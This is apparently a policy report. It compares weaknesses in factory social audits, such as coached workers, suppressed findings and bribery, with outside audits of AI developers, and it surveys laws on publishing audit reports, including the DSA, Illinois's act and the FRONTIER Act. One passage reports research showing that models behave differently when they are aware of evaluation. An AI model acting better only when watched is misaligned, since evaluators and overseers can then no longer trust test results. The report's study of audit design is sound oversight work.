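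Good interviewers can get around rehearsed answers by asking indirect questions. Hla Tun, a freelance auditor in Thailand and Myanmar, said that when workers all denied working overtime, he would ask whether they had been to the pagoda on Sunday, to find out if they had worked that day. But such questions don't make workers less afraid to speak. If the interview takes place in the factory, a manager may choose who attends, stay within hearing, or notice who was in the room for forty minutes. In 2020, only 10% of 250 large fashion brands said that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

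Figures from ELEVATE, a large social auditing firm, suggest how much auditors miss. In its survey of workers in Bangladesh, 30% said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, in 0.18% of cases. The figures for India were 28% and 0.8%. The survey figures are percentages of workers and the audit figures are percentages of audit results, so they are not directly comparable. Still, if nearly a third of workers have witnessed or experienced harassment, most factories of any size probably employ someone who could have told an auditor about it.

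Auditors find some violations that are then left out of the final report. Than T. (Human Rights Watch gave its interviewees pseudonyms) audited a factory in Myanmar for a Japanese brand and sent her supervisor a report with more than twenty findings, but it came back with nine. The supervisor explained that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Hla Tun found that a Thai factory was making women take pregnancy tests, and his lead auditor told him to put this in an email and leave it out of the report. A brand had paid for each audit, so having the buyer pay instead of the factory isn't enough if the buyer also wants the factory to pass.

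### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers nine areas, including health and safety. Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit in New York, wrote the standard and set up the body that accredited firms that could certify factories against it, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS). According to The Express Tribune, SAAS had accredited 21 firms, including the Italian company RINA, which had certified about 100 companies in Pakistan. Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, reports that RINA used a subcontractor to audit Ali Enterprises.

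The factory caught fire on 11 September 2012. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes barred windows and only one open exit. Some workers jumped from the upper floors, and many others died of smoke and heat. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* reported an early count of 286 deaths, while later accounts say that more than 250 people died.

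Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, said that managers put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors were due. If he was right, the two inspectors may have recorded the extinguishers accurately and still learned nothing useful about fire safety. Barred windows are harder to hide, because a factory can't remove the bars for a day as easily as it can put up extinguishers.

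RINA replied that the factory had complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. It reviewed the case with SAAS, the body that had accredited it. SAI suspended its work with RINA in Pakistan. RINA's explanation may protect it from blame, but by that account the certificate was out of date within weeks, and buyers rely on certificates for months or years.

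The owners kept using the factory's SA8000 certification after the fire. Their lawyer cited it to a reporter as proof that this was "a state-of-the-art factory that met international standards", according to an article preserved by News Sniffer.

Eight years later, a Karachi antiterrorism court treated the fire as arson. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that on 22 September 2020 the court sentenced two former workers of a political party, the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. The court did not sentence the owners. In 2023 the Sindh High Court upheld the death sentences and acquitted the gatekeepers. Campaigners objected that the trial had ignored the state of the building. They had a point, since arson doesn't explain why so many people could not get out.

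The victims' families had little success against the foreign companies. KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main buyer, made an initial payment of $1 million and later agreed to pay more. In 2019 a German court dismissed a lawsuit against KiK because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed. The News International reports that eight organisations complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) reports the campaigners' main argument that the certificate removed any reason for KiK or the owners to make the factory safer.

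### What predicts how many violations auditors record

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies to study which features of an audit make a difference on average, which testimony and disasters can't establish. They examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, and counted an average of 6.5 violations per audit of rules on child labour, forced labour, hours, wages, safety and similar matters.

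Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. They needed to do this because a bad factory will have more violations whoever audits it. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that it sent its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
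|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, rather than all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, rather than all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| Somebody on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
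| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more violations, which could be chance |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Later audits of the same factory recorded fewer violations, with nearly one fewer in the second audit than in the first and almost three fewer in the fourth. Factories may have fixed what auditors criticised or learned what to hide, and the number of recorded violations can't show which.

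Each effect is small, but they accumulate. If they multiply, as they do in the researchers' model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer, a difference of more than one violation in an average factory.

These modest differences don't show that social audits are mostly accurate. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could compare auditors only with one another. If workers are too afraid to talk, strict and lenient auditors will both miss harassment, and the data will show hardly any difference between them. In Gujarat, engineers measured the same chimneys again, so researchers could count the false reports directly.

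By contrast, *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights, argues that social audits are inadequate to detect even the most extreme abuses. That seems right about some abuses but too sweeping overall, since auditors who record 6.5 violations per visit are evidently detecting some problems. Much of what they check is visible, such as blocked exits, missing first-aid supplies and the state of the toilets. Human Rights Watch cites a separate analysis of 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017, which identified few findings on forced labour, discrimination or harassment. Auditors have to learn about those abuses mainly from people, who can be intimidated more easily than physical problems can be hidden.

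### How much is known about bribery

Most of the evidence that suppliers bribe social auditors is testimony. Paul S., who joins audit teams for certification bodies in India, told Human Rights Watch that after he found many violations at a plastic goods factory, its managers offered him about 100,000 rupees ($1,210) for consultancy under a "continuous compliance special arrangement". He understood this as a request to get them a certificate and refused. His account is specific and believable, but it is only one account, and auditors who accept such offers have little reason to mention them.

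The Gujarat experiment measured false pollution readings, and Short and colleagues found that auditors record fewer violations when suppliers pay the fee. Bribery might cause both, but neither study measured bribes. An auditor may record fewer violations because of a cash bribe, hope of another contract, or a sincere wish to be reasonable towards a friendly client, and the report looks the same in all three cases. Short and colleagues cite earlier work finding that auditors are laxer where corruption is common, which is suggestive but indirect evidence of bribery.

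A supplier often doesn't need to break the law to influence an auditor. Nester C., who owns an auditing firm, said that suppliers ask around to learn whether an auditor is "strict or flexible", and mention that a flexible one could expect 50 or 100 more audits. At $1,000 an audit, the extra work would be worth up to $100,000, far more than Paul S. was offered, and the supplier could put it in a contract.

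### Which of these methods could work at an AI developer

An evaluator auditing an AI developer works with logs, internal documents, interviews and tests of the models. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are the hardest for a developer to tailor. An engineer who wrote a worried message in March did not know that an evaluator would read it in October, but a written answer to an evaluator's question may pass through several lawyers.

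Forging logs would be harder than keeping a second wage book. A large developer's computers generate millions of entries, and a false one may conflict with others that the forger has overlooked. This protection may weaken, because developers have language models that could write many plausible entries. But a company that wanted to mislead an evaluator would more likely leave things out. It could supply the logs from seven systems and not mention an eighth, or let employees discuss awkward subjects in messages that delete themselves. METR and Redwood twice went back to OpenAI because of gaps in the data. Those gaps may have been accidental, but outsiders who receive incomplete data will often be unable to tell whether the omission was deliberate.

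Staging good behaviour is harder when evaluators stay for months, as Apollo's team is due to do at OpenAI, because hundreds of employees could hardly keep up a pretence for that long. But Apollo and OpenAI still disagree about how much the team can see. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented OpenAI's initial plans. He said the evaluators had access to its largest training run of this kind, the transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused. The safety group Nightingale expects that Apollo will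 probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

The models themselves can distort the evidence. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, much as a coached worker gives better answers in an interview, but without anyone having to coach it. More honest or better-paid evaluators can't solve this if they rely on tests alone. Records of what a model did during real work inside the company are a useful check, which is another reason to want complete logs.

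AI audits most closely resemble factory audits in their interviews. Infobae reports that Apollo's team speaks mostly to pre-approved employees and must put formal conversations on record and work on OpenAI's equipment, so the company could probably find out who had spoken to whom. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they would also make employees hesitate to criticise the company. Employees of AI developers often own shares too, so, like the garment workers who feared for their orders, they have their own reasons to want a good report. An engineer can find another job far more easily than a garment worker, though.

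### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published an article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation, of the leak and wanted to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages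 to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

The three deny sharing confidential information and think the stated reasons were a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email, which she had once had access to for work. By her account, she had asked the company to remove the access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive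 message by mistake, and reported it immediately.

OpenAI said the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it does not fire people for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but it told the Journal that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it objected to Wang's conduct for reasons other than the access itself.

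Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and may have legal reasons not to. A company is entitled to investigate a leak of its most valuable designs, and self-deleting messages would make any investigator suspicious, even though Korbak calls them normal security practice in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI could have told each person in writing which rule they had broken without revealing secrets publicly. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sympathises with the researchers but allows that mishandling information can mean anything from a pretext to something no employer could overlook.

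According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues now worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to say nothing to evaluators. An employer can therefore silence employees unintentionally, with the same result as a factory manager who threatens workers.

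On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November it announced the four embedded assessments, with the list of pre-approved employees. The list made the rules clearer, but Korbak was not satisfied. According to NPR, he told his followers that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

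### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence from other industries | Main difficulty at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews off site | Coaching and eavesdropping | Auditors' testimony, and surveys that revealed far more harassment than audits | The company may mistake them for leaks |
| Protection from retaliation | Threats | Testimony about workers' fears, but no measured effect | The company can give another reason for a dismissal |
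| Unannounced visits | Staged conditions | No clear effect in Short and colleagues' data, but part of the successful package in Gujarat | Evaluators need security clearance beforehand |
| Rotation of auditors | Friendship and bribery | Returning auditors record 4% fewer violations | Few people have the expertise |
| Cross-checking of records | Double books and missing logs | Purchase orders that could have exposed PIP | Most of the records belong to the developer |

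Off-site interviews address the worst weakness of social audits, but they are expensive. An auditor has to find the workers and travel to their homes, and has to consider what might happen to them afterwards. An engineer at an AI developer could easily meet an evaluator in a San Francisco café, but a private conversation about confidential work looks just like a leak. A company and its evaluator could avoid this by agreeing on a confidential channel in advance. A third party, such as a law firm that neither of them can dismiss alone, would keep a record of the conversations. If the company later suspected a leak, the firm could check the record without telling the company who had criticised it.

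Confidentiality helps less if the evaluator can't use what employees tell it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi, it may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps unverified claims out of the report, but it also means Apollo can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Evaluators will probably get the most from interviews by asking where to look. If an engineer suggests comparing the March and April logs, for example, the evaluator can check them without quoting her.

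Protection from retaliation needs a clear rule about what staff may say. Anthropic's autumn 2026 agreement with METR says employees should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as the architecture of its models. OpenAI instead allows only people on an approved list to share information. Anthropic's broader rule is better for an auditor, because the employee who knows about a problem is often someone nobody thought to put on a list. But the exception for architecture could matter a great deal. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning about new architectures that might make a model's reasoning impossible to monitor, and an evaluator who can't ask about architecture could miss that problem.

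A rule also needs a penalty, since an employer can always give another reason for a dismissal. An outside arbitrator could see the evidence whenever a company dismisses someone who has recently spoken to an auditor. The company would have to justify the dismissal to the arbitrator but could keep its secrets from the public.

The weak result for unannounced visits is a little surprising, given how many auditors blame advance notice. Short and colleagues' estimate is imprecise, so unannounced visits may still have a useful effect, but a factory that always has coached workers and false books in place needs little warning. Surprise visits are most useful against things that take time to hide, such as PIP's drums of unauthorised gel. An AI developer's undeclared training run might be another example, because the company can't move thousands of busy chips out of sight in an afternoon.

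Rotation doesn't have to mean losing an evaluator's expertise. The 4% difference in Short and colleagues' data comes from individual auditors returning to a factory, not from firms returning. An organisation such as METR could therefore keep its relationship with a developer and replace some of the team each year. The gain would be modest, and an evaluator with only three suitable people can't rotate them often. Training looks like a better option, as two additional courses were associated with an increase in recorded violations about as large as the decrease associated with a returning auditor.

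Cross-checking depends least on anyone having the courage to speak up. It compares records that different people keep for different reasons, since a company that falsifies one may forget another or be unable to change it. An evaluator could compare a developer's account of an incident with logs held by the cloud provider whose machines it rented. In the Hugging Face case, the victim also had logs, which OpenAI could not have edited. Developers could make their own records more trustworthy by sending a digital fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if anyone later alters or deletes an entry, the logs no longer match it. This would not catch an entry that was false from the start, so the evaluator would still need someone inside the company willing to report it.

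## Which laws require audit reports to be published or sent to authorities

Even if an evaluator gets complete logs and honest answers and finds that a developer broke its own safety rules, the audit may change nothing. If only the developer's managers read the report, they can fix the problem or ignore it. A regulator could order a fix, and a customer could buy from another company, but both need to know about the finding first.

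### Possible readers of a report

In order of increasing openness, an audit report can go to:

1. the managers of the audited company
2. its board of directors
3. customers or business partners who agree to keep it confidential
4. a public authority
5. the public, with redactions
6. the public, in full

California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the auditee alone. The White House accord extends disclosure to a committee of the board, which is to receive the external auditor's reports. Companies that sell cloud software often have an accountant report on their security controls and show the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

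Certificates can make an audit look more open than it is. When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the public learned that it had passed, but not which faults the auditors had recorded. Similarly, women who received PIP's breast implants could see the European mark on the product, but not the auditors' notes on faulty sterilisation, which stayed in the files until the courts examined them.

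Even under a law that reaches the fifth step, officials may learn no more from an audit report than the public does, because some laws give both the same redacted copy.

### The Facebook privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required it to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for twenty years, and Facebook chose PwC. The reports went to the FTC, and the public could get only redacted copies.

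In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the maker of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. The FTC announced an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers published the story, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty.

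Sending the reports to the FTC did little good because they were reassuring, and officials had no reason to investigate a company that had just passed. The lawyer Megan Gray, who studied the FTC's privacy assessments in 2018, criticised them for relying heavily on companies' own statements about their controls. FTC staff could not have corrected that weakness by reading the reports more carefully.

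Publishing the full report might have helped a little. Outside researchers already knew how much data Facebook's apps could collect, and some might have noticed if the report had skipped the subject. But this is a guess, and the researchers would have needed the details that Facebook was most likely to redact.

### The EU Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the service's compliance duty by duty and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor gives either of the last two opinions, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will change, or why it will not.

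Article 42 requires the company to send the complete audit report to its national regulator and the European Commission. Within three months of receiving the report, the company must also publish it, together with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as anything that would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users, but it must give the authorities its reasons for each removal.

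This arrangement is sensible because the authorities can compare the two versions. If a company labels an embarrassing finding a trade secret, it has to justify that label to authorities who have read the finding.

The first nineteen services under these rules published their first audits around the end of November 2024. The overall opinions were not much use to readers because, under the Commission's rules, one failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a badly designed complaint form can get the same overall result as one that fails to protect children, so readers have to compare long reports duty by duty to tell them apart.

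In 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group analyzed the risk assessments that the companies published alongside the audits. It found that the companies gave few figures to show whether their safety measures worked, and paid too little attention to risks created by the design of their services, such as the systems that recommend posts. The coalition could make this criticism only because the documents were public. It is much harder to establish whether publication has made the platforms safer. All the largest platforms came under the duty at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group without it for comparison.

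### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models require less public disclosure than its rules for platforms. The AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

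A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test its most capable models. It can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

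The public gets a summary of the developer's report only "if and insofar as" one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The developer initially decides whether it is necessary, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore follow the code without the public ever seeing an evaluator's findings. The AI Office, however, can act on what it reads, because its power to enforce the rules on these models began in August 2026.

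### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, comparing how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The law does not require the employer to send the full report to the city, and it does not set a minimum score for the tools.

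In their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the law by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law also applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply can publish nothing without explaining why. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't determine from a missing report whether an employer is breaking the law.

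An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints to enforce the law, and received two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls were sent to the wrong place.

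Few applicants could have complained, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. For AI developers, a public list of the companies required to publish would fix much of this problem, because anyone could see which company's report was missing.

### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

American state laws on advanced AI might have required published audits earlier, but legislators or governors removed the requirement several times. According to LegiPlex, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and give the state Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An earlier draft of its successor, SB 53, required audits starting in 2030, but the version he signed in September 2025 did not.

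New York followed a similar course. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state first passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, then removed it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also notes that neither state kept the audits that advocates had wanted.

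The remaining duties are to publish documents that developers write themselves. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report before it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. Neither law requires an auditor, so neither requires an auditor's report to be published or sent to the state.

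California has since required audits in a narrower field. Mondaq reports that Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Under the law, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The two sides in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from each other, so a family's lawyers might obtain an audit report that the company meant to keep private. But this would happen only after a child had been harmed, and the company could ask the judge to keep the report sealed.

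### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require an audit of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of the law as close to California's and New York's.

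The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any deviation. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber also requires the auditor to list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, apart from a fee that does not depend on the result.

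Under Illinois SB 315, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. According to DLA Piper (2026), this copy is redacted too. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens the new duty to audits under the Digital Services Act, but Illinois officials receive much less than European officials do.

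The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. But officials have no routine way to check whether a passage removed to protect cybersecurity was about cybersecurity.

The bill exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to hold full copies at some point. The Attorney General could presumably obtain one in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years. But suing to read a document is slow, and a prosecutor usually wants some evidence before suing. The state could solve this at little expense by having officials read the full report at the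 developer's office.

A developer that fails to have an audit, or to publish or send the required documents, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity will probably worry most developers more than the fine.

### Two audits under the FRONTIER Act

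The FRONTIER Act would create a national system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate checks by outsiders:

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
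| Who does it | A competent third party, which needs no licence | An IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing its models once a year for the ability to help build biological weapons. The compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the test each year. The IVO would assess whether yearly testing is frequent enough for models that change every few weeks. The second check is much more informative, because a developer with a weak framework could easily pass the first. Very large developers would have to undergo both.

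Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves much to an IVO's judgement, and two honest IVOs could disagree widely about the same model, so readers would need to see an IVO's reasoning as well as its verdict.

Daniel King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that a developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company could therefore spend well over $10 billion on research and avoid the assessment because it had not yet sold anything. The same gap would exempt it from the compliance audit, so there would be no audit report. King would apply the stricter rules to a company that exceeds either threshold, which seems right, since an unsold model can escape or be stolen as easily as one on the market.

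### Who would read the federal reports

The rules for the compliance audit resemble those in Illinois. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted report and send the redacted report to the federal Attorney General, any state attorneys general who had asked to receive reports, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the developer redacted anything it published, it would also have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy. Another clause is redundant because it gives the Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General access on request to the redacted report, which they would already have.

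An IVO's assessment would reach officials faster. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording of a finished report before the government saw it. From then on the steps would be as follows:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
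3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes its own summary of the report and a redacted copy.

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. That power would make a report much more useful to the Secretary than PwC's was to the FTC.

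The bill would also let the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in these assessments that look too broad. The Under Secretary could read the full report in private and would have to decide within 30 days. A developer that broke the publication rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The bill provides no equivalent review for the compliance audit, although the Under Secretary would have the full copy and could write rules on redactions for both audits and assessments.

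The bill exempts the assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests. That exemption is reasonable if the review of redactions works. But if an Under Secretary friendly to the industry approved every redaction, outsiders would have no other administrative way to get the information.

In both systems, and in Illinois, the developer writes the public summary, which is all most people will read. An auditor might find that a developer followed 46 of its 50 safety procedures but skipped the four that mattered most, and the developer could still truthfully open its summary with "92% compliance". Requiring the auditor to write, or at least sign, the summary would cost almost nothing.

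### How the regimes compare

| Law or code | Outside audit it requires | What officials receive | What the public receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yearly, of the largest platforms | Full report and reasons for redactions | Redacted report within three months | In force |
| EU code of practice | Outside testing of the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer's report, with available evaluators' reports | Summary of the developer's report, if necessary | In force, voluntary |
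| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly, of certain hiring tools | No routine report | Summary of results | In force |
| California SB 53 | None | No audit report | Developer's statement on the use of evaluators | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No audit report | Developer's own documents | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yearly, of large developers | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Audits from January 2028 |
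| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yearly, of large developers | Full copy to the Under Secretary, redacted copy to others | Summary and redacted report | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | At least two reports a year on very large developers | Full report, at the same time as the developer | Summary and redacted report | Bill in committee |

None of these regimes requires a developer to publish an auditor's full, unredacted report. An evaluator may publish more than the law requires if its contract allows it.

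A missing report would be easier to notice under the FRONTIER Act than under New York City's law, because large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary, who would publish the list. Missing reports are just as easy to notice under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

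The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. SB 1119's child safety audits would therefore probably survive. California's register of auditors would arguably survive too, because its duties fall on auditors, not developers.

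The word "new" is ambiguous. King takes the bill to override new state laws, which might leave existing ones in force. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, which already exist. If that reading is right, the bill could create a gap in audits, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, whereas federal compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in December 2027, Illinois would lose its audits a month before they were due to begin, and the first federal audits would not be due until the end of 2028.

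Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier discussion draft, which the same two sponsors released in June. King writes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's broader ban, and the sponsors cut the ban back to a few safety requirements. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

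On 19 November Trahan proposed a further retreat that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep more protective laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text. The same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

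That decision could be hard for the Illinois act. Its auditors check compliance with all the law's requirements for frameworks and disclosures, while the federal compliance auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. Illinois also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, which would cover a slanted summary of an audit. The federal bill's equivalent ban applies only to developers' published reports about new models. But the federal bill gives an official the full report and sets penalties that increase daily. A court might keep part of the Illinois act if it compared the laws clause by clause, or all or none of it if it compared them as wholes.

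Industry prefers a single national rule. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His argument is fair for many AI laws but weak for these audits, because Illinois exempts any developer with revenue of $500 million or less. He was more persuasive in saying that lawmakers need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards.

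LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new House, which may help Trahan's version. Two of the three panellists doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. One of them, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, said his state was considering its own compulsory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest if companies choose and pay the auditors.

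### Secrets, security and candour

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an audit private. A report might explain how an evaluator got past the system that monitors a company's AI agents, and a criminal could then do the same. It might also reveal a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which competitors could then copy.

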